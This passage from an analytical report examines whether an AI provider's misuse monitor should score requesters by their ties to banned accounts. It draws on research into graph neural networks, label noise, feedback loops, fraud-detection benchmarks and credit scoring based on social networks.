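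A graph neural network replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. It starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as its age and how many requests it makes. Each layer combines every account's list with its neighbours' lists, using weights adjusted during training to reproduce known labels. After two layers, an account's numbers reflect accounts two ties away, much as C's score came to reflect A. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes fraud detection as taking the network of accounts, the numbers for each account and some accounts already labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and producing a fraud score for every account.

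The main advantage is that, with good examples, the model can learn that a shared device matters and a shared campus does not, so nobody has to guess how much weight to give neighbours. Some versions also learn which neighbours to ignore, because fraudsters connect to honest accounts as camouflage. But if the examples are wrong, the model learns those errors too.

### When the first label is wrong

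Suppose the provider was wrong to ban A. A wins an appeal, and the monitor resets the score for A's own conduct to 0. If the provider had never banned B, the scores of B and C would now fall to 0 as well. But B is still banned and keeps its score of 1. C therefore stays at 1/2, and A, whose only tie is to B, now gets 1/2 too. The provider would ban A again under the same threshold, because of a ban on B that was based only on the mistaken ban on A.

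Reversing A's ban properly means finding every later score and ban that depended on it. A provider can do this only if it has recorded why it banned each account. Ideally, it would never treat a ban based only on an account's ties as evidence against other accounts.

*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) warns that graph neural networks can spread such mistakes too. The damage depends on the pattern of the errors. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2026) shows that random errors make neighbourhoods look more alike. By its formula, if one label in ten is wrong, an account whose neighbours are all innocent will appear, on average, to have 10 per cent misusers around it, and an account with 80 per cent misusers around it will appear to have 74 per cent. Random errors therefore make the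 groups harder to tell apart, but they don't make anyone's neighbourhood stand out without reason.

Errors that depend on who someone is can have the opposite effect. If a provider bans everyone on a campus network because of one student, the campus will look like a clearly defined ring of misusers. Kumar and Hemachandra confirm that such errors can make a neighbourhood look less mixed than it is. They also compared random and consistent errors on Cora, a standard test network of research papers linked by citations. An ordinary graph neural network assigned 81 per cent of papers to the right topic when 40 per cent of the training labels were wrong at random, but only 63 per cent when the same share were wrong in a consistent way, with papers on one topic always mislabelled as the same other topic.

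Researchers have developed ways to find wrong labels automatically, but many rely on the assumption in question, that connected people tend to share a label. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) treats a label as doubtful when it conflicts with the surrounding network, then corrects it using the neighbours' predicted labels. If a human reviewer had correctly cleared an honest translator at a firm that runs scams, the translator's label would conflict with those of all their colleagues, and a method like this could wrongly change it to fraudulent.

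Such methods do tend to mark correct labels as wrong when an account differs from its neighbours. Kumar and Hemachandra's method marks a label as suspect if removing that account makes its neighbours' surroundings look more uniform. In one test on Cora, a dataset of research papers, an early version marked 1,553 labels as wrong, but 599 of them were right, and these tended to belong to papers surrounded by papers on other topics. A variant that counted votes among neighbours did better, wrongly marking 213 labels out of 1,080, and the researchers added a further check to protect such papers. *DeGLIF* relies instead on a small set of labels known to be correct. A provider could use bans and clearances that people had checked one by one, based on the requester's own conduct.

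### How bans shape the next model

A provider that retrains its monitor will probably use past bans as examples of misuse, even though the monitor helped choose them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop. Some fraud detectors use such a loop on purpose because confirmed cases are scarce. *L2IR* (2026), for instance, describes a detector that adds its most confident predictions to its training labels and retrains from scratch, over several rounds. This can greatly extend a small set of good labels, but a confident mistake in one round becomes a training example in the next.

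A feedback loop can mislead the monitor about where misuse happens even when every recorded violation is real. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two areas each day, in proportion to the crime it has recorded there. Officers record crime only where they go. If the true crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the force eventually sends the officer to the area with the higher rate every time. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and on the initial records.

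A monitor that sends reviewers to accounts near banned ones could fall into the same loop. Reviewers would find violations there and count them as evidence that ties predict misuse, while similar violations elsewhere went unnoticed. Outside reports, such as the WhatsApp tip that led OpenAI to the Poipet scam network, help correct this bias. In the policing model, the first area should get 48 per cent of the visits. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46 per cent if residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, but only 29 per cent if they carry a twentieth.

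Bans also hide evidence that they were wrong, since the provider never learns what a banned account would have done. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the best one as the settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10% who have a certain trait. They all repay, so the retrained model treats the trait as extremely important, when the best model would ignore it.

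Valdrighi and colleagues suggest giving each rejected case a range of possible outcomes and training the model to do well in the worst case. In a lending simulation, this method did nearly as well as a lender that could see every outcome. A provider that counts each ban as proof of misuse fills in the missing outcomes with its own guesses, which is worse than leaving those cases out.

A model's probabilities can also become wrong over time. In a calibrated model, about 90 per cent of predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Graph neural networks are often underconfident on data similar to their training data, and *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) offers a correction that needs no retraining. Overconfidence is more dangerous to innocent people. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026),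 Bahi shows that overconfidence can appear when ties start to connect unlike accounts more often. This could happen when a proxy service begins to mix ordinary customers' requests with an attacker's.

Bahi describes the error with a single number, the calibration slope. If it falls from 1 to 1/2, predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are right only 75 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that the two kinds of account are equally common, so it would not give exact figures for something as rare as misuse. One simple correction restored calibration on all five real networks Bahi tested, but it required the true labels from the new data. Attempts to do without them were unreliable.

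A provider therefore needs some new labels for accounts that it did not select out of suspicion. It could get them by reviewing a random sample of accounts, with and without ties to banned users. But if 1 account in 1,000 misuses the service, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten misusers, and reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 9,990 innocent people to find them.

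## How much network features add to fraud detection

A requester's tie can be good evidence of misuse but add little if the monitor already has the same information. Tax authorities, insurers and social networks have dealt with this problem for longer than AI providers have. Researchers have measured how much fraud detectors improve with network features, which are numbers computed from a requester's ties, such as the share of linked accounts already banned.

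### Measuring the gain

The incremental gain is how much detection improves when a developer adds network features to a model that already uses the requester's own conduct. To measure it, the developer trains the same kind of model twice on the same past cases, once on the requester's conduct alone and once with the network features added, then tests both on the same later cases. The gain is the difference between the two scores.

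Suppose 100 misusers are active and reviewers can read 500 conversations a week. If a model that uses only each requester's own conduct chooses the conversations, the reviewers find 60 misusers. If a model that uses only the requester's ties to other people chooses them, they find 55. With a model that uses both, they find 63, only three more a week than with conduct alone, because the first two models mostly catch the same people.

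Suppose the developer had instead started from a weak model that uses only the age of each account and finds 20 misusers. Adding the same ties brings the total to 57, so the ties seem to account for 37 more. A large gain may therefore show only that the developer made poor use of each person's own record.

A test can also overstate how much network ties help by using information from the future, which researchers call leakage. For example, a test might check whether a monitor would have caught an account in March that the provider banned in June. If the network feature counts every friend banned by the end of June, it may include friends whom the provider found by investigating this account. The feature then looks like an excellent predictor, even though its value in March would have been zero.

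### Bankrupt companies, insurance claims and fake accounts

Some companies go bankrupt on purpose to avoid paying what they owe to social security. *GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* describes a way to find them by linking companies through shared resources, on the theory that some of those resources are the source of the fraud. An algorithm spreads fraud labels from known cases through this network, weighting ties by time, and a model combines the results with each company's own features. Such a method is most useful when a company is new and has little history.

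*Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) compares fraud detection models with and without network features. It gives each motor insurance claim a fraud score based on the claims connected to it, including claims for other kinds of insurance. Models that used only network features outperformed models that used only the details of the claim, and models that used both did best.

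Both methods start from known fraud, so they are open to the leakage in the March example. A fair test would score each company or claim using only fraud that investigators had confirmed by the scoring date. It would also have to account for the feedback loop that arises if investigators routinely examine everyone connected to a fraudulent claim.

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that classifies Facebook accounts using the network around them. Xu and colleagues estimate that, on the live service, it reduced abusive accounts by 27 per cent beyond those that other methods already detected. Those methods were already a strong baseline. According to Xu and colleagues, Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

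A live system can't use future bans, so this result avoids the most obvious kind of leakage. It is still an estimate, because Facebook can't count the abusive accounts it hasn't found.

### The Bitcoin benchmark

Companies rarely publish data on fraud networks, so much of the public research relies on one set of Bitcoin payments. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released it with Elliptic, a cryptocurrency analysis company, in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. It contains 203,769 transactions in 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Elliptic labelled about 42,000 of them licit and 4,545 illicit, the latter because the sender belonged to a category such as scams or ransomware.

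Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. They compared models that used only what the data set calls local features with models that also used summaries of neighbouring transactions, the ones the money came from or went to next. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and are low if either is low.

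| Model | Local features | With neighbours | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.457 | 0.481 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.004 |
| Random forest | 0.694 | 0.788 | 0.094 |

The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, gained the most. With local features alone, it caught about 662 of the 1,083 illicit transactions in the test period and wrongly flagged about 162 licit ones. With the neighbours' features added, it caught about 726 and wrongly flagged about 33. Most of the benefit went to innocent senders, with about 129 fewer false flags compared with about 64 more illicit transactions caught, so counting only the catches would miss most of the improvement.

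A graph neural network scored 0.628, and a version that also kept the transaction's own features separate scored 0.705. Both scores were well below the random forest's.

*The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) identifies what most of the anonymous columns in the data mean. Only the first 21 of the 94 local features describe the transaction itself. Nearly all the rest summarise the whole history of the Bitcoin addresses involved, and Elliptic calculated those histories after the end of the test period. A model could therefore use an address's later activity to judge its earlier payments.

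The same addresses also appear in both the training and test data, and every payment from an illicit address is labelled illicit. A model can therefore score well by recognising addresses from the training data. This is useful for catching known offenders, but a high score is weak evidence that the model can find new ones.

This makes the gain of 0.094 hard to interpret. The leaked histories strengthened the comparison model, which would make neighbours look less valuable than they are. But some neighbours were later payments that a monitor could not have known about when the money first moved, and including them would make neighbours look more valuable. Nobody can tell from the published scores which effect was larger.

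### Did the gain disappear?

Some recent tests seem to show that network ties add nothing on this data. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour (2026) added features such as the number of connections and centrality in the network, computed without using later payments. Average precision, which summarises precision across a model's ranked list of suspects, was 0.537 with or without them.

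The network features alone scored 0.049. Sorting transactions at random would score about 0.046, the share of illicit transactions in the test period.

But the model without the new features already had all of Elliptic's columns, including the summaries of neighbouring transactions, so Khaleghpour measured what a second set of network features adds to the first. The result doesn't contradict the gain that Weber and colleagues found, and it shows that more network features can add little once a monitor has one set.

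The data also limit what such features could reveal. No payment in the released network connects one time step to another, and the transactions within a step occurred within about three hours of one another. A scheme that moves money over several weeks would appear in this network only as disconnected fragments.

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, compared a random forest with several graph neural networks on the same columns. The forest reached an F1 score of 0.821 and the best graph network 0.689. Adding the graph network's output to the forest's inputs lowered the forest's score to 0.699, whereas Weber and colleagues had found that similar additions helped slightly. The forest's columns again included the neighbour summaries, so the comparison is evidence against a complicated way of using ties, not against using them.

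How researchers divide the data into training and test sets can matter more than any of these choices. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) examined an extension of the data that labels addresses instead of transactions. A random forest scored 0.846 when the training and test addresses came from the same periods, but 0.257 when they trained it on earlier addresses and tested it on later ones.

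Removing the remaining future information from the features brought the score to 0.291, about the same as a simple logistic regression's 0.285. Liang and colleagues did not test what ties add. But the fall from 0.846 to 0.257 is about six times the largest gain in the table above, so a small mistake in the design of a test could easily create a false benefit from ties or hide a real one.

### Simple averages against graph neural networks

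One data set can't show whether ties help in general. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten networks that contain fraudulent or otherwise anomalous members. Two of the models were ordinary tree models that received each account's own features, its neighbours' average features, and the averages of those averages, so they could draw on accounts two ties away.

The same learning method appears with and without the neighbours, so the difference in scores isolates what the neighbours add. The table shows average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A random ranking would score about the same as the percentage of anomalies in the data.

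| Data set and type of tie | Anomalies | Own features | With neighbour averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-Social (friendship) | 3.0% | 16.6 | 97.3 |
| Tolokers (working together) | 21.8% | 40.1 | 53.9 |
| T-Finance (payments) | 4.6% | 82.6 | 90.1 |
| YelpChi (linked reviews) | 14.5% | 84.0 | 91.1 |
| Elliptic (Bitcoin payments) | 9.8% | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| Reddit (posting in the same place) | 3.3% | 5.6 | 5.3 |

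Across nine of the data sets, excluding T-Social, the average rose from 55.0 to 59.0. The gain on Elliptic was small, as one would expect if its columns already include information about neighbours. The best graph neural network averaged 49.6, worse than XGBoost without any network ties. A developer who compared graph networks only with one another would have missed this.

Tang and colleagues suggest that anomalous accounts tend to form scattered clusters among normal ones, and that decision trees can separate these clusters more easily than graph networks. Their trees also keep an account's own features separate from its neighbours' averages, while a basic graph network blends the two. On Amazon reviewers, one such network scored 45.7, while an ordinary neural network that ignored connections between reviewers scored 87.3. For an AI monitor, keeping the two kinds of features separate would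 also make it easier to check how much of someone's risk score came from other people.

Later work partly supports the finding. Maganti also found that the random forest beat the graph networks on Elliptic's transactions. But when Liang and colleagues respected the order of events, the forest lost its advantage over logistic regression. GADBench mostly treats its networks as static, so its scores may not hold for accounts that appear later. The neighbour averages contain features and not fraud labels, which rules out the most direct form of label leakage.

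### When ties help

The T-Social results show that ties can contribute a lot when a monitor knows little about each individual. The dataset has only ten features for each account, and XGBoost performed poorly with those alone. Adding the friends' features made detection nearly perfect. On Weibo, which has 400 features for each account drawn from text, adding the friends' features raised the score only from 94.5 to 97.1.

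Poor individual data leave room for network features to help, but don't guarantee that they will. XGBoost also did badly on Reddit, and information about neighbours didn't help there. Two people who comment under the same post haven't chosen each other, and their connection may show only a common interest.

Network ties only help find people who offend with others or share resources with other offenders. Insurance fraud is often committed by groups, since a staged collision needs several participants. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) points out that relationships between fraudsters can last even as the fraudsters' visible characteristics change. Someone who files a false claim with no accomplice or earlier victim has no such relationship to detect.

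The most useful ties are also hard to fake or avoid. *SocialWatch* (Huang, Xie and colleagues) detects accounts that attackers have created or hijacked. It uses features that it describes as hard to mimic, such as how many connections an account has and how closely its contacts are linked. An attacker can create a thousand accounts that befriend one another, but cannot easily get a thousand real people to write back. A monitor gains little by linking accounts through a shared email address, because a new address is easy to get.

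Labels must also be recent enough to describe current offenders. But even recent labels did not help Weber and colleagues when the offenders changed after a dark market (a website for illegal trade) suddenly closed during their test period. Every model then performed badly, including a random forest that the researchers retrained after each time step with the correct labels.

### How the gain disappears

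The closure is an example of drift, a change in the cases a model receives after training. The share of illicit transactions also fell, from 11.6 per cent in training to as little as 0.3 per cent afterwards, according to Maganti. That alone would lower precision, but models also got worse at distinguishing illicit transactions from licit ones. In Khaleghpour's test, the chance that the model ranked a random illicit transaction above a random licit one fell from 98 per cent before the closure to 85 per cent for the steps around and after it.

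An AI provider can cause drift by enforcing its rules. For example, once Alibaba had moved to its second pool of accounts, a model trained on ties to the first might have mostly flagged innocent users of that pool.

Offenders may also hide behind their ties to honest people. Maganti argues that fraudulent Bitcoin transactions mostly have licit neighbours, so averaging over them makes the fraud look licit. In one experiment, a graph network scored 0.290 with the real payments between transactions, 0.316 with no connections and 0.380 with randomly shuffled ones. The same kind of network scored 0.689 elsewhere in the paper, so the experiment shows only that real ties can lower the score of a model that already performs poorly. A better-trained model might not have the same problem.

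Nodes with many connections cause a different problem. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same accountant and 20 of them are fraudulent. If the network feature records whether a company is connected to a fraud through its accountant, all 2,000 look suspicious. If it records the share of connected companies that are fraudulent, each has a value of about 1 per cent, which may be no higher than average. The second feature is fairer to the 1,980 honest companies, but it doesn't help find the 20 fraudulent ones.

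Neighbour averages can help even when a network has many ties. They helped in T-Finance, which has more than 500 payment ties for every account. A busy node's usefulness depends on whether the people it connects have something relevant in common.

Labels can come from earlier enforcement. Elliptic's labelling relied partly on rules of thumb about how licit and illicit senders behave, such as that illicit senders tend to combine fewer addresses in a payment. The models can also use the number of inputs to a payment as a feature. A model that learns this rule will score well even if it misses offenders who behave differently. On social networks, if moderators find abusive accounts by following friendships, a network model could look excellent for the same reason. A jump like the one on T-Social should be checked for this problem before anyone relies on it.

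### Applying this to AI misuse

The size of these gains does not carry over to AI misuse. It may not even carry over from Bitcoin to banking, since *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that Elliptic's data differ in kind from bank transactions. An AI provider differs from both because it has the text of what each person asked. Ties probably add little where one conversation reveals the misuse, but they should add more where the misuse is spread thinly over many accounts, as in Xiaomi's distillation campaign.

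AI misuse is also rarer than fraud, or at least harder to confirm. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 per cent of Facebook's monthly active users are abusive accounts, and anomalies make up between 1.3 and 21.8 per cent of each data set in GADBench. An AI provider may never learn whether someone who asked for a network scanner used it to break into anything.

GADBench included a test with few labels, using 100 training examples of which 20 were anomalies. Tree models with neighbour averages still outperformed the graph networks. In the same setting, averaging XGBoost's risk scores over an account's neighbours raised its mean precision from 37.5 to 38.9. With plentiful labels, the improvement was not significant. So network ties may help somewhat when a provider has few confirmed cases. But the researchers could check whether ties helped because they knew the true labels of the test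 accounts, which a provider would have to find out.

An AI provider doesn't need to review a large random sample if it only wants to know how many more misusers it catches by using network ties. Suppose a model with ties and a model without them each choose 500 accounts for review, and 400 accounts are on both lists. Both models catch the same misusers among those 400, so reviewers need to examine only the 100 accounts that each model chose alone. If they find seven misusers among the 100 chosen by the model with ties and four among the 100 chosen by the other, using ties catches a net three more misusers.

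The provider should fix both lists in advance, using only information available on that date, and should not tell reviewers which model chose each account. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that someone has a banned friend may mistake an innocent request for a guilty one, and the tie will appear to predict a verdict it helped produce. A difference between numbers as small as seven and four could also be luck, so the provider would have to repeat the comparison over many weeks before relying on it.

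## What lending shows about scoring people by their associates

A fraud detector looks for something that has already happened, such as a false insurance claim or a fake account. A lender deciding on a loan application has to predict whether the applicant will repay. The applicant has done nothing wrong by having friends in debt, and those ties can only help predict what the applicant will do. This makes lending a harder test than fraud of judging people by their associates, and a closer match for the requester who wants a network scanner and happens to know someone the provider banned.

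Lending has one advantage as a source of evidence, which is that lenders learn within a few years whether borrowers repaid. Researchers can therefore check the forecasts for everyone who received a loan.

### Friends who vouch and friends who lend

Some of the best evidence comes from Prosper, an American website where people lend to strangers. In its early years, a borrower posted a request, and lenders bid against one another to fund it, each offering at least $50. Borrowers could list other members as friends and join a group run by a leader. Friends and group leaders could write an endorsement on the request, and Prosper highlighted any bids they made. Friends and leaders did not have to repay the loan if the borrower failed to.

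*Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2013) found that borrowers with friends on Prosper were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less often. The size of these effects depended heavily on who the friends were and what role they played.

Freedman and Jin (2014) found less encouraging results in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*. They studied 293,808 requests from June 2006 to July 2008, of which about 8.5 per cent led to loans, and followed each loan for its full three years. They adjusted for the borrower's credit grade, the size of the loan and most other details lenders could see. The table therefore shows roughly what lenders could learn from each tie beyond the rest of the request. All differences are in percentage points.

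| Tie shown on the request | Chance of funding | Interest rate | Late or in default in a given month | Lenders' return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Membership of a group | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Friend's endorsement, no bid | +0.1 | +0.1 | higher | −0.8 |
| Friend's endorsement and bid | +3.4 | −0.6 | −4.1 | about +6 |

Lenders charged group members less interest even though they were slightly worse risks. A friend's endorsement without money behind it was also a bad sign. When the friend backed the endorsement with money, the borrower was much less likely to fall behind on payments, and lenders underestimated how good a sign this was.

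The two studies mostly agree when each kind of tie is considered separately, since Lin and colleagues also found fewer defaults on loans that friends had helped to fund. A friend who bids probably knows the borrower and could lose at least $50, whereas an endorsement costs nothing. An endorsement without a bid may be a bad sign, because a friend who knew the borrower well enough to endorse them chose not to risk $50. Another possibility is that the borrowers who asked for endorsements were those who expected trouble getting a loan. Friends endorsed 13 per cent of requests, but only 1 per cent had an endorsement from a friend who also bid, so a lender that treated all endorsements alike would mostly have relied on the misleading ones.

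Members of small groups also repaid better than members of very large ones, and so did members of groups based on a shared university, employer or place. Lenders mostly failed to tell these groups apart. Prosper had also made group membership a weaker sign that a borrower would repay by paying group leaders about $12 for each member's loan, which rewarded them for recruiting borrowers without checking them. After Prosper ended the payments in September 2007, group loans defaulted less often, and the share of borrowers who belonged to groups fell sharply.

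None of this required lenders to look at the friends' own debts. A friend's bid showed what someone who knew the borrower thought of them. An AI provider that finds a banned account among a requester's contacts has only that contact's record, not their opinion of the requester, and must assume that the two people are alike.

### What other people's debts add

Phone records allow a more direct test of that assumption. Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring*, combined data from a bank and a phone company in the same country. For each of about 22,000 bank customers, they worked out who had phoned whom in the three months before the customer received a credit card. They then checked which customers made three or more late payments within a year, and found that about 4.5 per cent did.

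The best models were random forests. With only the customers' personal details and recent spending, the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 89.9 per cent of the time. Adding the customers' own calling habits, such as how often they phoned, for how long and on which days, raised this to 92.3 per cent. Adding their contacts' late payments as well brought no further improvement, leaving the figure at 92.2 per cent.

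The contacts' debts had some predictive value. A model using only the number of a customer's direct contacts who had fallen behind still scored 77.0 per cent. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues don't report the result of adding the contacts' debts to a lender's ordinary data without the calling habits, so the debts might help a lender that has no other phone data. But a lender that can see whom a customer phones can usually also see how often.

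Defaulters had fewer calls with non-defaulters than chance would predict, as homophily would suggest, but they also had fewer with one another. Several of the network features that mattered most to the model's accuracy counted low-risk contacts. Ties may therefore have been more useful for recognising safe borrowers than risky ones.

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues recommend that lenders use call data only in an applicant's favour. This is easy to do with a conventional scorecard, which divides each variable into ranges and assigns points to each range. The lender keeps the points for having reliable contacts and replaces any deduction for unreliable ones with a neutral score.

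This rule protects people only if the lender doesn't ration its loans. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and gives 20 extra to applicants with reliable contacts. An applicant with 585 points now qualifies, and nobody loses. But if the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, that applicant, now at 605, can displace someone who has 600 points and no useful contacts. An AI provider that cleared flagged requests faster for people with trusted colleagues would face the same problem if its reviewers were short of time.

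People with little credit history have the most to gain. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, notes that new sources of data may help lenders assess applicants they would otherwise exclude for having a short history. The phone study supports this only indirectly. All of its customers already had a bank account with recent spending and had received the card, so the study can't show how well call data would work for people the bank had turned away.

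### When a partner's failure costs money

Ties between businesses can spread losses as well as reveal similarities. If a company's largest customer goes bankrupt without paying its bills, the company loses money and may go bankrupt too. *DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied such ties using Korean tax invoices from 2018 to 2023, which covered up to 985,000 firms in a year. Firms that had traded with a partner in default were more likely to default within the next year, whether they had bought from it or sold to it. The link was much stronger when the partner accounted for at least half of the firm's trade in a month.

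Kim and colleagues trained a graph neural network with separate layers for buying and selling. For 2021, among firms that had never defaulted, it ranked a random future defaulter as riskier than a random safe firm about 74 per cent of the time. The best model without information about partners managed about 65 per cent, and counting a firm's defaulted partners barely improved on that. But those simpler models didn't use financial statements, so there was a lot of room to improve on them. Kim and colleagues also didn't test decision trees with averages of the partners' features, which had done best in Tang and colleagues' comparison of fraud detectors.

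A tougher test added the network's predictions to the score that a Korean credit rating agency already used, which draws on current financial data.

| | Approved before | Approved after | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies | 51.6% | 58.5% | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| Sole proprietors | 36.1% | 47.2% | 0.14% | 0.11% |

Across the roughly 1.17 million companies in the test, the increase amounts to about 81,000 more approvals, with no rise in the default rate among approved firms. This is the best evidence here that ties can widen access to credit. It comes from a simulation, though, and the figures are net. The new score may have rejected some firms because of their trading partners that the old score would have approved, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many.

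The result doesn't carry over easily to friendships. A bank that lowers a supplier's credit score because its main customer has collapsed is responding to a loss the supplier will probably suffer. A friend's ban takes nothing from the requester and gives them no new reason to misuse the service. The nearest equivalent for an AI provider is a stolen login, which can let an intruder move from one colleague's account to the next. The connection between the colleagues is then a good reason to check the second account.

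### Choosing friends for the sake of a score

All these studies treat people's ties as fixed, but people who know that a lender looks at their friends may choose different friends. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models the effects of this mathematically.

Everyone in the model has a true level of creditworthiness. The lender can't see it, but receives an imperfect signal of it, such as a payment history, for the applicant and for each of the applicant's friends. People prefer friends who resemble them, so the friends' signals are evidence about the applicant. Let *c* stand for the reliability of each signal (one divided by the variance of its error) and *n* for the number of friends. The lender's best estimate is then

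[*c* × own signal + *c*/(*c* + 1) × sum of friends' signals] ÷ [*c* + *n* × *c*/(*c* + 1)].

If *c* is 1, each friend counts half as much as the applicant's own record. Suppose an applicant has a signal of 2, well above the average of 0, and three friends with signals of −1. The estimate is (2 − 1.5) ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. Dropping one friend raises it to 0.5, and dropping all three raises it to 2, though neither change makes the applicant more likely to repay.

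When people value their scores as well as their friends, they become more selective about befriending anyone less creditworthy than themselves. Since a friendship needs both people's consent, the more selective person decides whether it forms. Friends then resemble each other more closely, which improves the lender's accuracy because each friend is better evidence of a person's creditworthiness. But people also have fewer friends, which reduces accuracy because the lender has less evidence about each person.

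The next table applies Wei and colleagues' formulas to people who would have ten friends on average if scores didn't matter. Selectivity is 1 when people choose friends only for their company, and rises as they insist on closer matches. Accuracy is one divided by the expected squared error of the lender's estimate, so higher is better.

| Selectivity | Average number of friends | Accuracy with weak signals (*c* = 1) | Accuracy with better signals (*c* = 2) |
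|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

When the lender has better signals about applicants, scores become more accurate if people are slightly selective in choosing friends, but less accurate if they are very selective. When the signals are weak, any selectivity makes scores less accurate. This weakens the usual argument for scoring people by their friends, which is that it helps applicants the lender knows little about. Those applicants have weak signals, and their scores lose the most accuracy if people start choosing friends strategically.

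A second version of the model divides people into good and bad credit risks. If both groups want credit, the good risks become more reluctant to befriend the bad risks, and the bad risks also start to avoid one another. The bad risks can't be as choosy, because the lender comes to treat having few friends as a bad sign in itself. If the good risks don't need loans, they have no reason to change their behaviour, but the bad risks still avoid each other, so the people who most need credit lose friends who are in the same position.

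Isolation can also keep people poor. In one example, Wei and colleagues model four people who are bad credit risks but can work to become good ones, assuming that a friend's efforts make one's own more worthwhile. Two outcomes are stable. Either none of the four are friends and each has a 20 per cent chance of improving, or all of them are friends and each has a 50 per cent chance. In this model, the threat of losing friends can motivate people, but it can also leave them stuck in the worse outcome.

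This model is theoretical and uses no data on real borrowers. It assumes that people can tell how creditworthy someone is as soon as they meet, which is hard to believe of most acquaintances. It also leaves out people who pay for creditworthy friends. Prosper offers some evidence that rewards change ties, since the $12 payments appear to have drawn in weaker borrowers. About one in six loans with a friend's endorsement involved two borrowers endorsing each other. But in those cases people added ties to get credit. The model's gloomier prediction, that people would abandon real friends, still needs testing.

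### Would AI users avoid one another?

AI users can respond to scoring only if they suspect it. A provider that keeps its signals secret may delay that suspicion, but users talk to each other, especially after a ban that seems unfair. Security testers and others whose jobs involve requests that a cautious model refuses have the most reason to worry. Suppose a provider wrongly bans one member of a testing team, and the others notice that the model has started refusing their own requests. They might leave him out of shared projects until his appeal succeeds. He would lose his colleagues' help when he most needed it, and a newcomer with an unusual background might find it harder to join the team.

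Requesters can't control some of their ties. If the banned friend uploaded the requester's phone number, ending the friendship doesn't remove the number from the provider's records, so the requester might still be penalized.

Attackers would adapt more easily than borrowers, who have one identity and one credit history. An attacker can open a fresh account with no contacts, as the proxy services described earlier do in bulk. If only attackers take care to avoid suspicious ties, the people who still have such ties will increasingly be innocent. A provider could respond by treating accounts without ties as suspicious, much as the lender in the model learns to distrust a small circle of friends, but that would count against new users and people who prefer to work alone.

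Under the model, a little strategic behaviour might not make an AI provider's estimates worse, because a monitor that can read a requester's conversations has a much better signal than a lender with a thin credit file. But with that better signal, the provider also has less need for information about the requester's friends.

The harm also depends on the kind of tie. Discouraging people from sharing a payment card with a stranger doesn't make their lives worse. But friendships and working relationships are valuable in themselves, so a provider that counts them against people should include their loss among the harms of its monitor, even though that loss won't appear in its false positives.

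### Judged by fellow shoppers

Lenders have also judged people by strangers. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, news stories described credit card companies that treated customers as risky because of where they shopped. Congress asked the Federal Reserve to find out how common this was. For its *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* (2010), Federal Reserve staff surveyed 175 card issuers, which had to reply.

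Six issuers had used such information to cut credit limits at some point in the previous three years, and two had done so in November 2009. One of the six had looked at the behavior of customers with similar credit records who shopped at the same merchants. If those customers were doing badly, it might lower the limit of someone who had always paid on time. When setting a customer's card limit, others had considered how well the loans of that customer's mortgage lender were performing. In this report's terms, these are shared-resource ties, since the customers had only a shop or a lender in common.

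Over 25 months, these practices contributed to cuts for about 320,000 cardholders, roughly 1.2 per cent of all those whose limits the six issuers reduced. In November 2009 the number was 1,890, out of about 35 million whom the two issuers active that month had reviewed. (The report gives this as 0.00004 per cent of the two issuers' 53 million accounts, but it is about 0.004 per cent.)

Not all of these people were penalised for someone else's conduct. One issuer looked for new customers who took cash advances and also bought from places like jewellery or electronics shops, which judges customers on their own behaviour. About 90,000 cardholders had cuts linked to the identity of a merchant, and about 108,000 had cuts linked to the identity of their mortgage lender. Those figures are closer to the number judged by association, although some people may be counted in both.

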